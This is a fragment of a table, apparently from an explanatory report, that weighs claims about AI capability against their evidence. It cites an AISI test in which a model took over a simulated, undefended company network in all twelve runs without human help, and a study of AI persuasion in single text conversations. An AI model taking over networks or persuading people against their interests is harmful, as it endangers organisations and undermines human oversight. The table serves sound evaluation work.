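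| "AI can take over a defended company network" (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | Whole task from a foothold inside a simulated network; no human help; 12 of 12 runs; AISI ran the test with no defending staff | Setting |
| "AI can run a persuasion campaign better than experts" (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Component only; single text conversations with paid participants whom researchers had recruited | Scope |
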